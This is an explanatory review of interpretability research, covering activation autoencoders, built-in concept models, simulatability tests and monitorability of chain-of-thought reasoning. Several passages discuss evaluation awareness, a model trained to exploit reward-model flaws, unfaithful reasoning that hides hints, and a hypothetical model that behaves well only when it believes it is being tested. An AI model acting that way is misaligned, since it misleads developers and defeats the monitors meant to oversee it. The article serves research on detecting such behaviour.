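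Detection is a simpler test because the second language model only has to predict which texts activate the feature, not how strongly. Here each word can stand for one text, and the score is the average of the share of active words the model labels active and the share of inactive words it labels inactive.

| Description | Correlation | Active words found | Inactive words rejected | Detection score |
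|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Months" | 0.93 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 83% |
| "Months and weekdays" | 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| "Capitalised words" | 0.62 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

The correlation and detection scores are lowest for different descriptions. Correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations, so a description that misses "Friday" scores only slightly lower, whereas detection counts weak and strong activations equally. The procedure also makes the description "months" likely, because a language model given only the passages with the strongest activations may get no examples of weekdays.

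Neither score tests how the feature affects the model's output. If a researcher raises this feature's activation, the model might start writing numbers, as in "April 14", which none of the three descriptions predicts. Scoring by effect compares the description with the change in output. Only this kind of test checks whether a description holds under intervention, as a functional account must. The other two methods could give a high score to a feature that the model never uses, and even descriptions of features from untrained networks can score well.

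Researchers still use and extend sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), for example, includes preliminary work from June on a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. But a sparse autoencoder can represent an activation only as a sum of entries from a fixed dictionary. The dictionary may lack the relevant entry, and someone still has to interpret its entries.

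### Writing a description of each activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained them at Anthropic on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one position and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor predicts the activations from this text alone.

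The untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the verbalizer received a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor recovered the original activations from its descriptions. The reconstructor kept training on the same descriptions, and a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from writing unreadable text.

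Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, so the final descriptions still leave out 20 to 40% of the variance. A higher score does not guarantee readable text. In early runs without the supervised stage, the score sometimes rose while the descriptions turned into gibberish.

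### What the tests of these descriptions found

A good reconstruction does not show that a description is true, so the researchers also used five tasks in which they knew some of the information that the activations should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation. Scores improved with training in all three models, although some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. These changes barely reduced reconstruction quality, so the two networks were probably not passing information through a hidden code in the wording.

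Other tests changed the model's activations. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited this description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" only about half of the time.

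That result could mean only that the edit promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations. This made odd answers more common than adding a random change did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, small changes to the prompt alter how Opus behaves, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

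Many statements in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the statements about the input against the text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than those about details. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. A statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false. These checks work only for statements about the text, because there is no record of what the model "believes" against which to check the others.

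One such belief is that the model is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to reduce the rate of flagged responses. The measure can therefore be used to compare conditions, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model suspected a test 20% of the time.

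In another experiment, an automated investigator had to find out why a deliberately altered version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Developers had trained the model on fictitious research about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those flaws. With an NLA, the investigator could find this cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the NLA's verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so a correct description could have come partly from the fictitious research stored in its weights rather than from the activations.

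### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property, because a text can identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar method, developed independently by Chalnev, picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations. Picking one item from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, which ten arbitrary code words with two possible values each could supply without describing anything.

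*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores each statement separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This is stricter than scoring the text as a whole, but it does not test whether the statement describes what the model goes on to compute.

More training does not reliably reduce false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, present a method for limiting its growth, which implies that the rate can also rise. They attribute part of the problem to asking for a single best reconstruction. Suppose one description means that an activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another means that it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability. In both cases the best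 single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Their method instead rewards the verbalizer for conveying the whole distribution. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in information while limiting the growth of false statements.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs can reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint that influenced an answer, or an undisclosed fabrication. All three abilities improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made them worse. Using activations from several layers and positions, along with other changes, improved the results and reduced false claims.

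### Building named concepts into a model

Researchers use both kinds of autoencoder to look for meaning in a model after it has been trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs instead chose the concepts before training their model, Steerling-8B. It has 8 billion parameters and fills in blocks of 64 masked tokens rather than generating text strictly from left to right.

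The list of concepts began as free-form labels that a language model attached to 44 million passages. The researchers clustered the labels and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,700 named concepts. A smaller model then marked which concepts occurred in each passage of the training text. Steerling also learns about three times as many unnamed concepts, to capture information the named ones miss.

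The concept module sits between the last layer and the output. It splits the final activations into three parts, and because the step from there to the word scores is linear, each token's score splits in the same way:

score = *K* + *U* + *R*

*K* is the contribution of the named concepts, *U* is that of the unnamed concepts, and *R* is that of the residual, which is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. The sum is exact because it includes *R*, which corresponds to the reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder.

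Four metrics measure how well the module works. Concept loss is the cross-entropy between the concepts the model detects in new passages and those passages' labels. The model estimates a concept's probability at each token and combines the estimates, so a concept with probability 0.1 at each of three tokens has a probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 of occurring in at least one of them. The loss is averaged over all the named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as in a test of the labelling model, giving every concept the same tiny probability would produce a loss of about 0.002. Steerling's loss is also 0.002, so this is weak evidence that it detects concepts well.

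Concept independence loss measures the linear relation between the named and unnamed parts of the activations, averaged over all pairs of their coordinates. It is 0 if the two parts are unrelated. It has no upper limit, and doubling both parts would multiply it by 16, so the value means little without a comparison.

Concept contribution is the share of the output score that passes through the module:

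(|*K*| + |*U*|) / (|*K*| + |*U*| + |*R*|)

If *K* = 2, *U* = 5 and *R* = 1, the share is 7/8, or 0.875.

Known concept alignment tests whether the names given to concepts fit their directions. Each named concept has a direction that raises the scores of some tokens more than others. A language model receives the name, a one-sentence description and the tokens with the largest increases, and rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens match the concept. The metric is the average rating over a random sample of concepts.

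### How the metrics change with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of computation and fitted a curve to each metric. All four metrics improved with scale, in models like Steerling and ordinary models that write from left to right. The values below come from the curves for Steerling's design, so they show the trend rather than results for individual models. The last column instead gives the values measured for Steerling after a second, shorter stage of training.

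| Metric | Curve at 1/1,000 of Steerling's computation | Curve at 1/100 | Curve at full computation | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 9.7 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

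The curves account for only half to three quarters of the variation between the smaller models. A second fit, which treats model size and amount of training text separately, accounts for more. It predicted an independence loss of 0.62 for Steerling. The measured loss of 1.55 is much worse than that, but better than the curves predicted. The second fit also shows that larger models separate named from unnamed concepts better, while more training text mainly improves the match between concepts and their names.

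### What the concepts cost in capability

The most direct evidence comes from the smaller models, which the researchers trained on the same data with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module causes a small disadvantage that stays fixed as models scale. The smallest models are a poor guide to this effect, because the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling.

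Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, ranged from 48.2% for Llama 2 to 67.3% for OLMo 2 and averaged about 58%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 55.4% for Llama 3 and about 45% for the five comparison models together. These models differ in data and design as well as computation, so the gap does not measure how much the concepts reduce performance.

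The researchers also tried removing the residual, which forces every prediction through the concepts and makes their contribution exactly 1. Capability fell enough that they kept the residual.

### What a high share shows about the names

Steerling's share of 0.88 means that the residual is a small part of the total size of the terms that form a score. The concepts still may not determine the score, because the formula ignores the terms' signs. If *K* = 5, *U* = −5 and *R* = 1, the share is 10/11, or 0.91, but the concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the residual.

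The share also counts unnamed concepts in full. In the earlier example with a share of 0.875, named concepts supply only 2 of the 8 units. Reporting |*K*| separately would show how much of the output passes through named concepts.

Even a high share for named concepts would not show that the names are accurate, because shuffling them would leave *K*, *U* and *R*, and therefore the share, unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) separates the requirement that each concept mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user from the requirement that the concepts determine the output. For example, a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that its contribution to the score would still be exact, although its name would be incomplete.

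Evidence about the names comes from a separate study with human annotators, who saw words typical of the passages that carried a given label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. When they rated possible names without knowing who had written them, the automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people averaged 3.50. These results support the list of concepts, but the words came from labelled text, so the study did not test what Steerling's internal directions mean.

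The alignment score does test those directions, and a score of 3.8 out of 5 suggests that most of them favour fitting words. The second stage of training directly encouraged this with an objective that pushed each concept towards its typical words. Before that stage, without this encouragement, the score was 3.73.

A stronger test is to change a concept and observe the output. The researchers added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's activations, one at a time, and had a language model rate from 0 to 2 how clearly each concept appeared in the output. Before the second training stage, the average rating was 1.07, compared with 0.03 without the intervention, but about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. After that stage, the average was 1.25. Many concepts therefore affect the output as their names suggest, though the second stage had trained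 the model to respond to this kind of change.

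## Predicting a model's behaviour from outside

The researchers tested Steerling's concepts by changing something inside the model and looking at what it wrote. Behavioural interpretability needs only a model's inputs and outputs, including any explanation or reasoning the model writes.

### The case for starting with behaviour

People who use a language model want to know when they can trust it, how to steer it, and what it will do in situations they haven't tried. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that findings about a model's internals cannot answer these questions about behaviour on their own, because researchers need behavioural evidence to establish what an internal finding means.

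Belief is one of their examples. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. If it succeeds on new sentences, they may conclude that the model represents truth. But "widely believed by experts" applies to almost the same sentences as "true", so the probe may have detected that property instead. Even a perfect signal for truth would not distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the situation. A belief should respond to evidence but stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance can shift with the stakes. Researchers would therefore have to observe a model in many situations to find out which it has.

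Friedman and Duede also take an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in an electric field they produce, and they adjust the field when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first studied this adjustment with signals that covered the whole fish. After observing how the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produce signals confined to a small area. Experiments with these localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

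Some questions about a model can be answered without internal evidence. Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and gave them a related choice, such as disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Anyone who runs a model in long conversations can use this result without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

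Behavioural tests also work on closed models, whose developers let outsiders send prompts but not inspect weights or activations. Jumelet adds that the tests are useful for comparing models with different architectures.

The argument about belief is stronger against probes than against interventions, because an experimenter can swap an activation in many situations and observe the behaviour each time. Friedman and Duede do not reject internal methods, but they doubt that these provide even the largest part of the explanation. They also accept that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and see this as a reason to draw conclusions slowly.

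Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection, that behavioural tests can reveal unsafe outputs but rarely explain what caused them. They focus on changes between versions of a model. In their invented example, a medical assistant recommends calling for urgent help in 90% of emergencies, but in only 20% after a change to its prompt. An observer who had learned the first version's behaviour would now predict the wrong response in most emergencies. Repeating the tests would reveal the drop but not its cause.

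### Accuracy and predictability

Behavioural interpretability concerns how often an observer correctly predicts a model's behaviour, which can be very different from the model's benchmark accuracy. The table shows four imaginary models that each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is "yes" for half of them.

| Model | Correct answers | Observer's forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
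| Always answers "no" | 50 | "No" | 100 |
| Answers at random | About 50 | Anything | About 50 |
| Makes 5 mistakes with no pattern | 95 | The right answer | 95 |
| Gets all 20 questions with a double negative wrong, and no others | 80 | The right answer, reversed for double negatives | 100 |

An observer who knows the subject gets 95 forecasts right for the model with 5 mistakes without having seen that model, but needs to know something specific to the model that fails on double negatives to forecast its answers. A test of predictability therefore needs enough of the model's mistakes to distinguish these cases. It also needs a baseline, which is the accuracy of an observer who lacks the information being tested.

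### Comparisons that change one thing

The simplest way to learn a model's rules from outside is to change only one feature of the input. Linguists do this with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, where only one is grammatical. The usual score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

A high score reveals the model's rule only if the test includes sentences for which the plausible rules give different answers, such as "is" under one rule and "are" under another.

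| Opening | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| Behind the cabinet, the keys | are | are | is |

The first opening cannot distinguish the rules. Among these candidates, only the subject rule fits a model that prefers "are" after all three openings. A model that follows the nearest noun gets one of the three wrong, but an observer who knows this rule can predict all three choices.

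Jumelet warns that the strength of such evidence depends on which alternative explanations the researcher has considered. Friedman and Duede similarly call for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Even a rule that passes such tests describes only the model's outputs. Several different computations could produce those outputs, just as several networks computed the absolute value.

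Researchers can also apply this method to ordinary conversations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system in which one language model investigates surprising answers from another. The investigating model edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Researchers can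 predict mistakes on untested functions from the conclusion that Gemma relies too heavily on parameter names.

CHIVE collects many responses because a model's output can change for no apparent reason. For example, a small edit to a prompt might change a story character's name from Sarah to Anna. In their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by at most 15. Renaming Gemma's parameters moved the rate by 83 points.

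### The gain from an explanation

An observer can also use an explanation written by a person, another program or the model itself. Simulatability is how much more accurately the observer predicts the model's outputs with the explanation than without it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) treats simulatability as another name for Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded evaluation, which tests whether explanations are useful to people.

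Suppose an observer correctly predicts 60 of a model's 100 new answers without an explanation and 75 with one. The gain is

0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

There were 40 wrong predictions to correct, so the explanation achieved 15/40 = 37.5% of the possible improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this share the normalised simulatability gain:

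(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Gain and normalised gain can rank explanations differently. An explanation that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% has a gain of 5 points but a normalised gain of 50%. Normalised gain is also less stable when the baseline is high. If an observer predicts 98 of 100 answers correctly without the explanation, one more correct prediction raises the normalised gain from 0 to 50%.

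An explanation that produces a gain of 15 points on 100 questions may have corrected 20 predictions and spoiled 5. In that case, uncertainty from the choice of questions alone gives a 95% range of roughly 6 to 24 points, which is too wide to tell a modest benefit from a large one.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

An explanation can reveal the answer it explains. For instance, "the reviewer praises the acting" makes it easy to guess that the model called the review positive. Counterfactual simulatability avoids this by having the observer predict the model's answer to a related question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. The observer first makes a prediction after seeing the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question, then predicts again with the explanation added.

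*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "do dolphins swim?" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user would then expect "yes" to "do starfish swim?", and if the model answers "no", its explanation has misled the user.

Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced two scores for this test in 2023. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, counting only new questions that the explanation seems to settle. If the claim about aquatic animals leads an observer to expect "yes" to ten questions and the model answers "yes" to seven, precision is 70%. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher when they are more varied. An explanation that applied only to different kinds of dolphin could have high precision but would have low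 generality. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and that more plausible explanations were not more precise.

Precision has no baseline, so it can be high even when an observer would have predicted the model's answers correctly without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues also note that some new questions test knowledge the explanation does not contain. In an example from the 2023 study, a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. Predicting its answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

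These scores are easiest to apply when the answer is "yes" or "no". For longer text, Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that an explanation can narrow the possible outputs. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article on the Paris Olympics opening ceremony to mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording.

### Results from 2026

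Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations that 18 models gave for their own answers, including closed models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models judged 7,000 pairs of real or realistic cases, deciding, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. In most datasets, the cases in a pair differed in at most two recorded features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers.

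Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The benefit varied by subject, averaging 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases and 6% on moral dilemmas involving road accidents.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%. The explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

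Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the more capable ones. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which the stated principle rules out.

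To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models. Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. However, explanations from other models, which had only the question and the answer, provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it does not depend on a model reporting its own reasons.

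Explanations may help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants sometimes abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects reliably.

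In the same study, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language model acting as observer and by about 15 points for a stronger one. These observers could decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, which is low for questions with two possible answers.

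The choice of new questions also affected the results. People's accuracy rose by 6 points when the new question included extra background facts, but fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. The baselines ranged from 36% when the new question reversed an assumption to 82% when it changed a word such as "some" to "all". A gain in accuracy therefore depends on the questions and the observer as well as the explanation.

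### Observers that solve the task themselves

Language models are convenient observers because experiments with people are slow and expensive, but the models may predict correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Some classifiers identified a person's occupation from a biography, the emotion in a comment, or whether a film review was positive.

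For each classifier, the researchers chose equal numbers of texts that it had labelled correctly and incorrectly. An observer that always predicted the correct label would therefore score 50%. Several observers scored above 70% knowing only the task and the class names, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They may have done so because they found the same texts confusing or because some of the "correct" labels were wrong.

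Explanations added little to these scores. On film reviews, the observers gave the correct label almost every time, whatever explanation they received, so they missed nearly all of the classifier's mistakes. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The observers averaged 71.2% with each method. Explanations made the clearest difference on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the observers could rely less on their own judgement.

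Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops observers from solving the task directly, but an explanation can still raise their scores by revealing what a label stands for. Poché and colleagues deliberately wrote explanations that did only this, such as one that associated Class_0 with the word "surgeon". These explanations revealed nothing about how the classifier made its decisions, yet they scored higher than every real method the researchers tested. The researchers recommend including such an explanation as a control, using more examples that the classifier gets wrong, and testing several observers.

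An observer can sometimes predict a model's answer by solving the task themselves. A baseline without the explanation, like the one Mayne and colleagues used, accounts for this. The remaining gain may still not come from information about the model, because a general hint about the subject could also help. Comparing a model's own explanations with those of other models tests this more directly, and in that comparison the model's own explanations had only a small advantage.

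### Whether stated reasons mention what changed the answer

Many models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. This text is part of the output, so a behavioural observer can use it. It would be especially informative if it included the considerations that determined the answer.

The standard test plants a cue in the prompt, such as a note suggesting that the answer is B, and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to B when the cue is present, the cue probably mattered, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model chooses the suggested answer on 20 of 200 questions without the cue, and on those 20 plus 60 more with it. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 15 of those 60 cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. Repeated runs are necessary because some answers would have changed by chance.

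Anthropic researchers used a test of this kind in 2025 and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models are now old, and the test has become less informative. Mayne and colleagues argue that the test depends on cues easily swaying models' answers, which happens less as models become more capable. When few answers change, there is little reasoning to score. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether reasoning was faithful.

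Planted cues are also a narrow sample of what influences a model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on tests with hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues instead use CHIVE to look for influences that occur naturally. In reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

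Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, using the measured results of earlier edits. The trained models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which were absent from their training. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. Predicting the effect of a proposed edit is easier because the edit already supplies a possible cause.

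Other researchers test stated reasoning by altering the model's weights, which takes them beyond purely behavioural evidence.

### How monitorability is scored

A chain of thought can be useful even if it omits some causes of an answer, because a safety team may only need to know whether a model did something specific, such as relying on a hint or cheating on a programming task. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, which reads the reasoning, the actions or both.

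Their score multiplies two rates:

share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags × share of cases without it that the monitor clears

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves properly in another 100. A monitor flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second. Its score is the product of these two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores about 0.25. Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from getting a high score by always giving the same verdict.

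The score weights both kinds of error equally, which may not suit the intended use. If a model cheats in 1 in 1,000 runs, this monitor would on average catch 0.8 cases of cheating and raise about 100 false alarms per 1,000 runs. The score also depends on the monitor, since a more capable one may notice evidence that a weaker one misses. To measure how much the reasoning helps, researchers compare the score with that of a monitor that sees only the actions, much as simulatability compares predictions with and without an explanation.

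Guan and colleagues found that most of the leading models of 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. But in September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Developers therefore have to measure monitorability again for each new model, because good results for earlier models may not hold for later ones. A lower score could mean that the monitor missed more cases or that it raised more false alarms, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

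### Models that help people understand them

In all these tests, the observer receives a fixed explanation or reads what the model happened to write. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a model talks with a person, keeps track of what the person does and does not understand, and uses this to help the person understand the model better. They compare this to a teacher adapting a lesson to a student.

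For example, a person might want to know which answers a model rates highly. The model could show the person examples, have them judge new ones, and use their mistakes to choose what to explain next. The person might learn that the model gives higher ratings to flowery language. Kim and colleagues also hope models could teach people concepts that no human yet has, such as new chess strategies.

They suggest two ways to measure success:

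- If the aim is to learn about the model, the person predicts how it will respond to new examples, and the experimenter compares the predictions with its actual responses. When nobody can obtain the correct response directly, the experimenter can measure success at a related task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.
- If the aim is to improve the model, the experimenter measures whether the person's changes make it behave more as intended. Kim and colleagues concede that this may measure improvement rather than understanding.

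The prediction test is a form of simulatability test and needs similar controls. People may improve only because they have seen more of the model's answers. A fair comparison would give another group equal time with examples or a written explanation, then test both groups on the same new cases.

Such experiments are hard to repeat because each person's replies change what the model does next. Kim and colleagues propose using language models in place of people during development, while keeping human understanding as the final goal. Later results from Hong and Roth and from Poché and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a language model's predictions often differ from a person's, and it may answer correctly without having learned anything from the conversation.

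The approach also depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model could mislead the person, and they consider methods that inspect the model's internals better suited to high-stakes safety work. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its own behaviour. They suggest that the person and the model could investigate it together, with the person proposing changes to the input and the model responding to each one. Their paper offers hypothetical examples rather than experimental results, so it does not show that such conversations would make people better at predicting a model.

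## Whether knowledge of the internals predicts behaviour

Testing a model's outputs shows how it behaves only on the inputs tested, and researchers disagree about whether studying its internals can help predict its behaviour on others. Supporters of internal methods argue that the same mechanism produces the output for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so anyone who understands it can predict what the model will do on untested inputs. Sceptics reply that explanations of language models are partial, that researchers check them on familiar text, and that the parts they describe may work differently on other text. Such an explanation could pass every ablation test and still predict the model's behaviour wrongly.

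### Questions that outputs cannot settle

A narrower argument for internal methods is that they are more useful when developers can't judge a model's outputs, or can't obtain the inputs that would expose a problem. If developers can see a problem in the outputs, such as flattery, they can usually collect examples and train the problem away, and interpretability is unlikely to do better.

If all the X-rays of pneumonia in a training set come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B, a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Its accuracy on this data would be the same either way. Testing it on healthy X-rays from hospital A would show which it had learned, but these may be expensive to collect. In 2024, Marks and colleagues deliberately built a similar case from biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They identified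 the concepts that a classifier relied on and removed those related to gender. They needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors to produce an accurate classifier of professions.

In the extreme case, a model behaves well until its input contains strong evidence that nobody is testing it, and testers cannot construct such an input. No behavioural test can then distinguish it from a trustworthy model, but their computations differ because only the untrustworthy model's depends on whether the situation looks like a test. Telling them apart therefore requires internal evidence, which current methods may not be able to supply. This applies only when testers really cannot construct the revealing inputs, and trying harder to construct them is often the simpler remedy.

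### A failure predicted from a circuit

Gao and colleagues used one of their weight-sparse circuits to make a forecast about new inputs. The model has to finish a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit does this in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket produces a signal.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, because it attends to them almost equally.
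3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of brackets stays the same. The table below uses invented numbers, with a signal of 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and a threshold of 0.07.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average signal | Brackets the model closes | Correct number |
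|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | Two |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray opening brackets | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | Two | One |

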